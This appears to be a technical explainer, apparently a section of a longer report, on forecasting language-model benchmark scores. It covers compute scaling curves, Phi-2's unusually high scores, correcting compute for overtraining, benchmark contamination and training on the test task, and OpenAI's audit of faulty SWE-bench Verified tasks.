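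The number of attempts can change a score a lot. A model with a 30% chance of solving each question will solve about 83% of them at least once in five independent attempts, but a model that always solves the same 30% and never the others will still score 30%. The forecaster therefore can't convert a single-attempt score into a five-attempt score without results for individual questions. The forecaster must also specify how the final answer is chosen, since being right once in five attempts is much easier than picking the right answer from the five.

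Reinforcement learning can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while lowering the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. Cheng and colleagues often found this pattern on mathematics problems when they allowed 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task, reinforcement learning raised both of Qwen's scores, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts.

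A testable forecast might read: "By 30 June 2027, the best public model will solve 70% of this benchmark's tasks on its first attempt, using the published agent, no internet access and at most $5 per task." If developers report only results with better tools or larger budgets, someone else can run the model under the stated conditions. Pimpale and colleagues published their simple agent's code, so others can check the forecast for that agent by running it, without relying on a similar agent from a leaderboard.

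## Small models that score above their compute

In December 2023, Microsoft released Phi-2, a base model with 2.7 billion parameters. Its training took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, and the LLaMA curve forecasts an MMLU score of 34% for that much compute. Phi-2 scored 57.9%, almost as high as LLaMA 30B, which used 12 times the compute. The forecast was 24 points too low, a larger error than the one for Falcon-180B, whose forecast was too high.

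An error in the compute figure can't explain the miss. Microsoft Research's *Phi-2* reports that training took 14 days on 96 A100 chips. An A100 can do at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so at the usual 30–50% utilization the run took 1.1–1.8 × 10²² FLOP. That is less than the $6ND$ estimate, and using it would make the miss slightly larger. More likely explanations are the quality of the training text and how the developer divided the compute between model size and data, which a compute total doesn't reflect.

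### Where Phi-2 beat the curve and where it didn't

If Phi-2 were simply more capable than its compute suggests, it should beat the LLaMA curve on most tests. The table shows forecasts of Phi-2's scores on six benchmarks, based on its compute. The forecasts come from applying the same fitting method to the four LLaMA models' scores, using data from Ruan and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Actual | Residual (points) |
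|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.5% | 49.4% | +37.9 |
| MMLU | 34.3% | 57.9% | +23.6 |
| ARC Challenge | 49.4% | 61.0% | +11.6 |
| Winogrande | 70.0% | 73.5% | +3.5 |
| HellaSwag | 76.1% | 74.9% | −1.2 |
| XWinograd | 68.4% | 52.7% | −15.7 |

Phi-2 did far better than forecast on programming and academic questions, about as forecast on everyday common sense, and much worse than forecast on XWinograd, where guessing gives 50%. XWinograd covers several languages, and *Fietje* (2024), which adapted Phi-2 to Dutch, describes the original as English-centric. Phi-1.5, an earlier model with 1.3 billion parameters, similarly scored 17 points above the LLaMA curve on MMLU but exactly on it for HellaSwag, at 63.8%.

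The choice of baseline also matters. Qwen1.5-1.8B used slightly more compute than Phi-2 and scored 46.7% on MMLU, 12 points above the LLaMA curve. About half of Phi-2's lead over that curve is therefore due to how weak LLaMA's smallest models were on MMLU, and only the rest is specific to Phi.

### Synthetic text and distillation

The Phi developers wanted text that resembles a textbook. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes how they made Phi-1.5's training data. They chose 20,000 topics and had a language model write about 20 billion tokens on them, covering science, daily activities and other general knowledge. They added the 7 billion tokens they had used for Phi-1. People wrote only 6 billion tokens of this collection, all of them filtered computer code. Ruan and colleagues list 150 billion training tokens for Phi-1.5, so training must have gone through the collection five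 or six times.

For Phi-2, Microsoft added web pages filtered for educational value and quality. According to *Fietje*, the dataset had 250 billion tokens, which Microsoft repeated to reach 1.4 trillion. Microsoft also says it transferred knowledge from Phi-1.5 into the larger model. This added little compute beyond Phi-2's own training, since training Phi-1.5 took only about 5% as much.

Distillation is training a small model on the output of a larger one. In the strict version, the small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that the larger "teacher" model assigns to each token. In the looser version, the student is trained on text the teacher generated. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Phi-4 Technical Report* that the earlier Phi models largely distilled the capabilities of GPT-4.

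The student's compute total leaves out all the compute the teacher used. Ruan and colleagues call Phi a clear outlier in compute efficiency and think the uncounted compute for generating its training text is the likely reason. A rough calculation suggests that this compute explains only part of Phi-1.5's high score. At two operations per parameter for each token, a teacher with 200 billion active parameters would use 8 × 10²¹ FLOP to generate 20 billion tokens, seven times the compute used to train Phi-1.5 itself. Adding this raises the LLaMA forecast for Phi-1.5 on MMLU only from 26% to 30%, while the model scored 43.9%. For generation alone to explain the whole gap, the teacher would have needed about 2 trillion active parameters, or the developers would have had to discard most of its output.

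The teacher's training took far more compute than the student's, but there is no obvious way to assign a share of it to the student, because the teacher has many other uses. For forecasting, it's probably better to treat access to a strong teacher as a separate input. A curve fitted to small models from 2023 will underestimate the scores of small models that learn from much better teachers, even if nothing else about their training has changed.

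### How general the improvement was

Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 59.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 47.8% for Llama-2-13B, which has five times as many parameters. Microsoft acknowledged that public benchmarks might leak into training data, so it also ran its own private tests. Phi-2 beat Mistral-7B on average in those tests, and Mistral-7B beat all three Llama 2 models, even though Llama-2-70B had done better than Mistral-7B on most of the public tests. This is useful evidence that Phi-2 had done more than memorise benchmark answers, but Microsoft chose the private tests and didn't publish them.

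In its announcement, Microsoft claimed that Phi-2 outperformed Llama-2-70B on multi-step reasoning, meaning coding and mathematics. Microsoft's table supports this for coding (53.7% against 38.3%) but not for mathematics (61.1% against 64.1%).

Besides general ability or memorised answers, a model's high scores can come from real skills that happen to be the ones popular benchmarks test. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) had models write without a prompt and sorted the results. Phi and SmolLM, another family trained on synthetic data, produced more question words than other recent models, which suggests that their training text contained many questions and answers. Phi-2's uneven scores fit this explanation well. Phi-2 was probably much better at textbook questions and short programs than its compute suggested, and its MMLU score is probably weak evidence of its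 other abilities.

### What the observational law made of Phi

An observational law should predict Phi's performance better than a compute curve, because it starts from the model's actual scores. Ruan and colleagues found this on BIG-Bench Hard, where Phi's results did not fit the curve based on compute but did fit the one based on capability components.

The published formula for GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning would give Phi-2 a score of 6% if the model had used its compute as efficiently as Llama 2. With Phi-2's actual benchmark scores, the forecast is 69%. Microsoft reports 61.1%, which is about 8 points below that forecast but about ten times the compute-based figure.

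However, this isn't an out-of-sample test, because Phi-2 used less compute than Llama-2-7B and so was one of the 47 models to which Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula. The formula also gives XWinograd a negative weight, so Phi-2's failure on that test raises its forecast in mathematics. If Phi-2 had scored the 68% on XWinograd that the LLaMA curve predicts, its GSM8K forecast would have been 61%, almost exactly right. Odd weights like this one matter more when a model has an unusual profile of scores.

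Phi's advantage also shrank as the models grew. On the LLaMA curve, a model needs 70 times Phi-1.5's compute to match its MMLU score, but only 13 times Phi-2's compute to match Phi-2's. Between Phi-1.5 and Phi-2, the score rose by about 0.65 logits for each tenfold increase in compute, compared with 1.10 for the slope that LLaMA and Qwen1.5 share. A forecaster who knew Phi-1.5's score and used the shared slope would have predicted 69% for Phi-2, 11 points too high. Ruan and colleagues found a similar pattern with chain-of-thought prompting, which helped Phi models at a much smaller scale than other families, but its benefit then grew more slowly with scale.

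A forecaster therefore can't account for better data just by adding a fixed amount to the intercept. Two models are weak evidence about a slope, but they are reason enough for caution when extrapolating from a very small model trained on excellent data.

### Why overtraining can look good or bad

The other hidden input is how compute is divided between parameters and training text. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter. The usual rule, from the Chinchilla experiments, is about 20 tokens per parameter.

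An overtrained model scores higher than expected for its parameter count because it has seen far more text than other models of its size. But a larger model trained on less text would have made better use of the same compute, so the overtrained model should score lower than expected when a forecaster plots scores against training compute.

Phi-2 trained on about 520 tokens per parameter. Allowing for this overtraining would make its score more surprising, so overtraining can't explain why Phi-2 scores above the compute curve.

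### Correcting compute for overtraining

Owen's correction, which Pimpale and colleagues adopted, replaces a model's compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss. It starts from the Chinchilla loss formula in the first section,

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where the letters are constants of the loss formula and have nothing to do with accuracy or the sigmoid. Let $l = L - E$ be the part of the loss that training can remove. The task is to minimise $6ND$ while keeping $l$ fixed.

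Raising $N$ by 1% costs exactly as much compute as raising $D$ by 1%. At the cheapest combination, the two increases must also reduce the loss equally, or the developer could save compute by shifting some of it from one to the other. This gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

The two terms also have to add up to $l$. Solving both conditions together gives

$$N_{\text{opt}} = \left(\frac{A(\alpha+\beta)}{\beta\, l}\right)^{1/\alpha}, \qquad D_{\text{opt}} = \left(\frac{B(\alpha+\beta)}{\alpha\, l}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

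and the corrected compute is $6N_{\text{opt}}D_{\text{opt}}$. Anyone copying the formulas from the appendix by Pimpale and colleagues should check that the outer exponents cover the whole fraction, since the printed version appears to apply them only to the denominator.

The coefficients published with Chinchilla are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. For Llama-3-8B, the model-size term is 0.175 and the data term is 0.084, so $l$ is 0.259. The model that reaches that loss with the least training compute has 26 billion parameters and trains on 2.3 trillion tokens, which takes 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Meta used 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so by this estimate Llama-3-8B took twice as much compute to train as the larger model would, but takes a third as much to run.

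The models used to fit the curve need the same correction. It hardly changes the three smaller LLaMA models, but LLaMA 65B falls from 5.5 to 4.7 × 10²³ FLOP because, by these coefficients, it trained on too *little* text for its size. Refitting the MMLU curve to the corrected figures gives

$$\text{logit}(p) = -0.925 + 1.634\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{C}{10^{23}}\right).$$

The table compares forecasts for Llama-3-8B, which scored 66.5%. Each forecast uses the four LLaMA models and the same floor and ceiling.

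| Input | Forecast | Residual (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 39.2% | +27.3 |
| Training compute | 69.5% | −3.0 |
| Corrected compute, original coefficients | 62.3% | +4.2 |
| Corrected compute, replication coefficients | 50.3% | +16.2 |

Judged by raw compute, Llama 3 seems to have been slightly less efficient than LLaMA. After the correction, it scores above the curve, which makes more sense because Meta had another 14 months to improve its data and methods.

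### How far to trust the correction

The last row of the table uses coefficients from Besiroglu and colleagues' 2024 replication of the Chinchilla fit, which Pimpale and colleagues describe as a refinement. They are $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2{,}085$, $\alpha = 0.348$ and $\beta = 0.366$. These values reduce Llama-3-8B's corrected compute to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP and quadruple the residual. Llama 3 beat the corrected curve with both sets of coefficients. In compute terms, its recipe was 1.4 times as efficient as LLaMA's with the original set and 4.4 times as efficient with the replication's.

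The replication is probably the better guide. For a model with Llama-3-8B's loss, the replication's coefficients give a best ratio of 19 tokens per parameter, while the original coefficients give 89. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-examined the original experiments and found that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter held up well, even with recalculated parameter counts. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) also used the Chinchilla data and got exponents very close to the replication's.

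The larger residual may still be unreliable. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* calls the two-variable formula a relatively poor fit to the Chinchilla data and recommends more flexible regression methods, although those methods and the formula roughly agree on the best division of compute. The best ratio of tokens to parameters may also differ between training recipes. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) estimates it at 60 ± 38 for the Pythia models.

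The coefficients are especially uncertain when the training runs all have similar ratios of tokens to parameters. Model size and data then rise together, so the fit can't separate their effects on the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to two sets of runs on Wikipedia text. The value of $A$ was 4.26 million for one set and 239 for the other. Correcting Llama-3-8B requires a formula that still works at 1,875 tokens per parameter, far above the 160 of the most overtrained models in the Apple experiments.

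One alternative to the correction is to predict accuracy from parameters and tokens as separate inputs, as one of the Apple formulas in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* does. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on Pythia, it fitted the existing models more closely but didn't significantly improve the forecast for the largest one. That model had only 25 tokens per parameter, so this is a weak test of the method on overtrained models.

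Pimpale and colleagues used corrected compute throughout their backtest, so their results don't show whether the correction reduced the error. A forecaster can check by making each forecast with and without the correction. If the two forecasts differ by more than a few points, the forecast range should include both.

### Whether knowing about the data improves forecasts

Liu and colleagues tested this directly. They collected 92 base models from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters, and recorded what was known about their architecture and training text. When developers hadn't disclosed the training text, the researchers estimated its composition from 5,000 to 10,000 passages of the model's free writing. For models whose true share of web text was known, the estimated share had a correlation of 0.92 with it.

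They then predicted benchmark scores using decision trees, with and without this extra information. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the benchmarks. Lambada tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage.

| Benchmark | Log-linear formula, size and tokens | Trees, size and tokens | Trees with extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada | 9.6 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
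| HumanEval | 8.6 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| GSM8K | 11.0 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| MMLU (five examples) | 8.4 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| HellaSwag | 4.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 |

The extra information reduced the error on every benchmark tested, by 3% to 28%. On MMLU, the error fell by less than half a point. Replacing the log-linear formula with decision trees helped ten times as much, even though both used only model size and training tokens.

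These errors come from cross-validation. Liu and colleagues divided the models into three groups at random, fitted the trees to two of the groups and predicted the third. The predictions are out of sample only in a narrow sense, because the groups used for fitting can include other models from the same family. They also kept only the features that reduced the error, and seem to have chosen them using the same 92 models, which would make some improvement almost certain.

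Most importantly for forecasting, decision trees can't extrapolate. They give the same prediction for every model larger than any in the data. Liu and colleagues say they aimed for accuracy within the observed range. Nobody seems to have shown that data variables improve forecasts for later models. An outsider would also need to know what the new model's training text contains, which leading developers rarely disclose.

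#### Controlled runs

The comparison of existing models suggested that when code makes up more than 20–25% of the training text, programming scores rise and language scores fall. A share of 15–25% seemed a good compromise. But models trained on a lot of code also differ in other ways, so Liu and colleagues trained several 460-million-parameter models that differed only in their mix of text.

The results mostly agreed with the comparison. About 8% code was best for language tasks alone, and 15–25% for language and programming together. More web text generally made answers less truthful, though the model with 50% web text had a slightly lower loss on the truthfulness test than the one with 30%.

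These runs are good evidence that the mix of text matters at fixed size and compute, but weaker evidence of how much it matters in a large model. Each run trained on only 10 billion tokens and used about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.01% of Llama-3-8B's training compute. The models were too weak for accuracy to show reliable differences, so Liu and colleagues compared losses instead.

Architecture seems to matter less than data. After correcting for the tendency of noisy results to look large, Liu and colleagues found that each of three common modern design features was associated with scores only about 1.5 to 3.4 points higher. Those differences may partly reflect age, since newer models are more likely to have the features and also tend to have better data.

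### Small models since Phi-2

Microsoft's phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and almost the same architecture as phi-3, so its gains must come mainly from data and training methods. Abdin and colleagues report that it substantially surpassed its teacher, GPT-4, on science and mathematics questions, which they take as evidence that their methods go beyond distillation. This is plausible, because developers can check a teacher's answers and keep only the good ones, and because post-training adds other skills. But the Phi developers have concentrated on this kind of question, so the result doesn't show that phi-4 surpassed GPT-4 in general.

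More recent results suggest that small models catch up much faster in some subjects than others. According to curves that Zhang and colleagues fitted to the best post-trained models, going from 13 billion to 130 billion parameters would raise the attainable score by only 5 points on MATH Level 5, to about 99%, but by 24 points on MMLU-Pro, to about 76%.

A forecaster should expect a new small model to score far above an old compute curve in mathematics, but by a much smaller margin on tests of broad knowledge. The developer's previous small model is probably the best single guide to the size of the margin, as long as the new one has a similar teacher and a similar ratio of tokens to parameters. If either has changed a lot, the previous model's margin may no longer apply.

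## Training aimed at the benchmark and leaked test questions

Phi-2 scored 24 points above the LLaMA curve on MMLU, possibly because its training text contained many questions and answers. A score above the curve can mean that a model is more capable than expected for its compute, or only that it is better prepared for the test. The difference matters to forecasters because some preparation helps on any similar test, while some helps only on questions the model has already seen.

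### Kinds of preparation

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Much of it is probably accidental, since most benchmarks and most training text are on the web. Careful developers screen for it. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning in different words.

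Training on the test task means training on material that resembles a benchmark's task without containing its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) introduced the term in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* and don't consider the practice cheating. They note that the developers of Qwen and OLMo 1.7 put instruction data into pretraining, and that the developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some pretraining text to look more like question answering.

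Data selection can be a less direct way of training for a benchmark. The Gemma and Llama 3 developers tried different mixtures of ordinary text and used benchmark scores to choose between them. This can favour text that helps on those benchmarks, even if nobody writes practice questions.

A developer can also raise its average published score without changing the model by publishing only the good results. Suppose a model is on trend on average across ten benchmarks, with residuals that have a standard deviation of 5 points. The five results that most exceed the trend will average about 3.7 points above it.

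Leaving out some of a benchmark's tasks could have a similar effect, though the reasons are usually technical, such as tasks that won't run reliably. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Epoch AI itself leaves out 16 tasks, which would change GPT-5 mini's score on the public leaderboard only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

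### Giving old and new models the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, divided into those trained before and after November 2023. They chose that date because developers' reports began to mention practices like these around then. They fitted accuracy to

$$A = r + \alpha\max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta\cdot\text{new},$$

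where $r$ is the guessing rate, $c_e$ is the point at which scores start to rise and "new" is 1 for the later models and 0 for the others. The coefficient $\theta$ is therefore the newer models' average lead at equal compute. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material and tested it again. The material was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, whose lead practically disappeared on both benchmarks.

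The result is less certain for GSM8K than for MMLU. In a related analysis of the same models, the remaining lead was close to zero on both, but its standard error was 0.9 points on MMLU and 3.2 points on GSM8K. The data therefore can't rule out a remaining GSM8K lead of up to about 6 points.

On harder benchmarks, the same treatment removed less of the newer models' lead, although the lead still vanished on GPQA and MuSR. It fell by 40% on BIG-Bench Hard and was no longer statistically significant. It fell by only 19% on MMLU-Pro, to 2.4 points, and by 33% on MATH Level 5. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that their practice material didn't suit these two tests. For example, most of the practice questions had four options, while MMLU-Pro questions have ten. When they cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the lead after fine-tuning was 1.6 points and no longer significant. Some of the newer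 models' advantage on these tests may still be real.

#### Why leaked questions are not the main explanation

Changing the question format gives good evidence that the newer models had trained on the task rather than memorised the questions. MMLU lists four answers and asks for a letter. The standard versions of ARC Challenge and HellaSwag don't list the options, and the tester instead checks which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation. The newer models had no significant lead on either test in this format, but a large lead appeared when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions in the MMLU format. When they removed the list of options from MMLU, the newer models' lead on that test disappeared.

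A model that had memorised the questions should have had some advantage in both formats. Results on GPQA support the same conclusion. Its owners restrict access to the questions to keep them out of training data, yet newer models still outscored older ones until all the models had the same practice.

Before fine-tuning, Qwen1.5 looked far superior to Pythia and Llama 2, but afterwards all three families followed very similar trends in compute. The intercept that forecasters fit to each model family may therefore reflect how much the developer trained its models for the benchmark more than the developer's efficiency.

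#### Practice makes small models more informative

Before fine-tuning, the older models rose above chance on MMLU at about 10²² FLOP. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice examples, they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰, and a straight line in log compute explained 95% of the variation in accuracy, up from 63%. A developer whose small models all score at chance could fine-tune them in the same way to see a trend earlier. However, the resulting forecast would apply to a large model given the same practice, and could be too high for one without it.

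### Choosing pretraining text that resembles the benchmark

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) measures what developers can achieve by openly selecting training data to match benchmarks. Its method, benchmark-targeted ranking, converts benchmark practice questions and 10 million web documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It ranks each document by its similarity to the closest question, then trains a simple classifier to recognise high-ranking documents in the whole collection. The developer keeps the top 10% of the text.

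The researchers trained more than 500 models with 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP and compared their average accuracy on ten standard benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag. For the same accuracy, models trained on the matched text needed 1.8 to 2.8 times less compute than models trained on text from strong existing filters, and 4.7 times less than models trained on unfiltered text. Leaked test questions don't explain the gain, because targeting the benchmarks' practice questions worked as well as targeting the test questions, and removing documents that overlapped with the test set lowered average accuracy by only 0.2 points.

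The effect looks smaller in points than in compute. In a longer run with 7 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the model averaged 66.5% with the matched text from one collection, 64.8% with the strong filter and 63.3% with no filter. Scores on these benchmarks rise slowly with compute at that level, so a gain of a few points corresponds to a large increase in compute.

The gain over unfiltered text also varies by benchmark, from a factor of 10.4 on ARC Easy to 1.8 on Winogrande. A forecaster who corrects for a developer's data with one compute multiplier will therefore mispredict some benchmarks, even if the average is right.

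### Testing models on new questions

The most direct way to check for leaked questions is to write new ones of the same kind. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that human annotators wrote to match GSM8K in the estimated number of solution steps and the size of the answers. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 of the new ones, so the new problems were probably no harder.

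GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B can't have seen GSM8K, because their training data predates it. They scored about the same on GSM8K and the new questions. Without this control, a lower score on the new questions could simply mean that those questions are harder for models.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. With test sets of this size, chance can produce a difference of nearly 4 points for one model, so a consistent drop across a family is better evidence than a single result. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's questions also tended to have larger drops, which suggests partial memorisation.

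GSM1k can detect leaked questions but not training on the test task, because practice on similar problems should help equally with GSM1k and GSM8K. Newer models' 19-point lead on GSM8K at equal compute is therefore compatible with the finding that leaks accounted for at most 8 points of any model's score.

New test questions stay new only until developers train on them. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, avoid this by testing models on mathematics competitions as soon as they take place, and they mark any model released after the competition. They found strong signs of contamination on AIME 2024, but models also performed impressively on harder competitions that had only just taken place. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, likewise uses all 33 problems of the February 2026 HMMT competition to test models whose training data is older.

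Competitions have few problems, however. If a model solves 85% of AIME's 30 problems and answers each four times, treating all 120 answers as independent gives a standard error of 3.3 points. But four answers to one problem are little guide to performance on others, so the standard error in predicting the next competition's score could be as high as 6.5 points. Competitions also differ in difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 84% on AIME 2025 and 67% on HMMT from the same month. A simple comparison of scores before and after a test's publication can't separate such differences from the effects of leaks, so a forecaster needs control models that can't have seen either test.

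### Predicting one benchmark from another

A forecaster who can't write new questions can check whether a model does suspiciously well on one benchmark given its scores on others. Zhang and colleagues, whose capability boundaries appear earlier, did this for AIME 2025. If the scores on two tests both follow sigmoids in compute, their logits should lie on a straight line. They fitted

$$\text{logit}(y) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{logit}(m) + \gamma\cdot\text{after} + \varepsilon,$$

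where $y$ is a model's accuracy on AIME 2025, $m$ is its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 older mathematics problems, and "after" is 1 if the model came out after AIME 2025 began on 6 February 2025. MATH-500 was already public when every one of these models came out. Leaked AIME questions could have helped only the later group, so they should make $\gamma$ positive.

The estimate from 90 models was positive, with a p-value of 0.15. If there were no real shift, chance would produce an estimate at least this large in about 15% of such samples. An ordinary 95% confidence interval would run from a small negative shift to more than twice the estimate, so the result is consistent with both no contamination and a substantial amount.

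Even a clear positive shift wouldn't have proved that questions leaked, because many of the later models had reasoning training, which may help more on AIME than on the easier MATH-500. A shift of zero wouldn't have ruled out a leak either. Some models released after 6 February must have finished training before that date, which would dilute the effect, and a few contaminated models could leave the average almost unchanged.

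MATH-500 may be contaminated too. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) finds that pretraining left Qwen2.5 susceptible to contamination on widely used benchmarks, including MATH-500. If later models had inflated MATH-500 scores more often than earlier ones, the regression would predict AIME scores that were too high for them, which would hide the effect of leaked AIME questions. Training on competition mathematics in general would raise both scores, so it might not show up in the regression.

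The method is more useful when a model has a very large residual on a single benchmark. A forecaster can then compare that model with others built on the same base, as with the "Benchmaxx" model earlier. Zhang and colleagues note that independent teams usually reproduce a broadly useful improvement, so a jump that appears in only one model is suspicious.

### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

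Leaked answers and faulty tests both affect scores on SWE-bench Verified. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model has to change the code without seeing the tests that will grade the change. OpenAI selected the tasks in 2024 after three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidates.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

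| Fault | Share of audited tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 35.5% | The tests require a function with a particular name that the description never mentions |
| Tests too wide | 18.8% | The tests check fixes for three problems, but the description covers only one |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

OpenAI audited only difficult tasks, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500. If a model without inside knowledge fails all of them, it can score at most about 84%. Pimpale and colleagues assumed a maximum of 100% when they forecast a score of 87% for January 2026. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%. Epoch AI had previously estimated an error rate of 5–10%, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

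OpenAI also found that some of the tasks had been in models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model recalled it in its written reasoning from a later version of the software.

To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the task's official solution and up to 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. A separate check made sure that GPT-5 hadn't given away the answer. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID.

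This is strong evidence that the tasks were in the training data, but OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model memorized or how many points this added to its score. A model that reproduces a fix when prompted might also have solved that task without training on it. OpenAI reports that a model trained on a task was more likely to solve it, because its training data included details that the tests required but the task description left out.

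Faulty tests lower the score of a model that hasn't seen the tasks, while remembered solutions raise the scores of other models by letting them pass those same tests. The 31 nearly impossible tasks alone are worth 6.2 points. The two errors can cancel and make a model's score match the forecast exactly, so a small residual on this benchmark doesn't mean the score is sound.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro too, but less often, and no model reproduced a complete solution word for word.

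### Whether preparation builds real skill

But training a model on the kind of task a benchmark tests makes it better at that task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and athletes came to see it as a good way to train. Someone who wants a model to answer mathematics questions has no reason to object if its developer trained it on mathematics questions.

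A model can still have real ability even if its training data contained test questions. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama-2-70B.

Testing whether a gain carries over to different tasks helps distinguish skill from narrow preparation. In the study of matched pretraining text, the models aimed at the ten standard benchmarks came first on those ten but third on 39 others, where they scored 44.2% compared with 46.3% for the ordinary strong filter. Models aimed at those 39 benchmarks instead scored 65.0% on the original ten, just above the filter's 64.8%. Broad preparation seems to build general ability, while preparation for a few popular tests partly sacrifices other skills.

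Another way is to give every model the same preparation and see which ones keep their advantage. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, did this for models that other teams had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math. They first trained each model on a single problem with a known answer. They then trained it on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding it for agreeing with its own most common response. Before this training, the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models scored an average of 27 points higher than their base model in published results. Afterwards, the difference almost disappeared. Only DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a much stronger teacher model, kept a consistent advantage.

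Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. They may be right, but their base model, Qwen2.5, may have seen some of these benchmarks in pretraining, and extra training on the questions could help it retrieve memorised answers. Wang and Heckel trained on half the questions and got nearly the same scores on the other half, which shows that the method doesn't depend on having practised those exact questions. Earlier leaks could still have affected both halves. They saw a similar pattern in Llama models, which makes leaks a less likely explanation for the whole result.

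Giving models equal preparation can also teach them the skill being tested. The 600,000 problems in the GSM8K experiment probably taught the older models some mathematics as well as the format. The experiment shows that developers could close the gap with little extra training, about 0.03% as many tokens as Llama 2's pretraining, but it does not show that the newer models' ability was not real.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the forecast. A forecaster who only wants to predict the published score can treat preparation for the benchmark as one more input, and can reasonably estimate it from the developer's past habits. Someone who wants to know what the model can do needs its score on new questions, and preferably on a different kind of test.

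### How inflated scores distort the curve

Contamination can also produce a misleading residual for an uncontaminated model, because leaks may have inflated the scores used to fit the curve. Suppose three models trained with 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP would score 40%, 50% and 60% without leaks. A straight line is accurate enough here and correctly predicts that a clean model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP will score 70%. The table shows how the prediction changes if leaks add 6 points to some of the fitted scores.

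| Inflated models | Forecast at 10²⁵ FLOP | Residual of the clean model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0 |
| All three | 76% | −6 |
| Only the largest | 78% | −8 |
| Only the smallest | 66% | +4 |

In the second and third cases, the new model looks disappointing although nothing is wrong with it. The error is largest when only the largest model's score is inflated, because that also makes the slope too steep. This is plausible on an old benchmark, since larger models are often newer and their developers had more time to pick up its questions by accident. Training on the test task also makes the new model look disappointing if its developer does less of it than earlier developers did.

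If the next model's score is inflated too, the same curve may predict it well. The forecaster would then accurately predict a misleading score, and would notice the problem only after switching to new questions.

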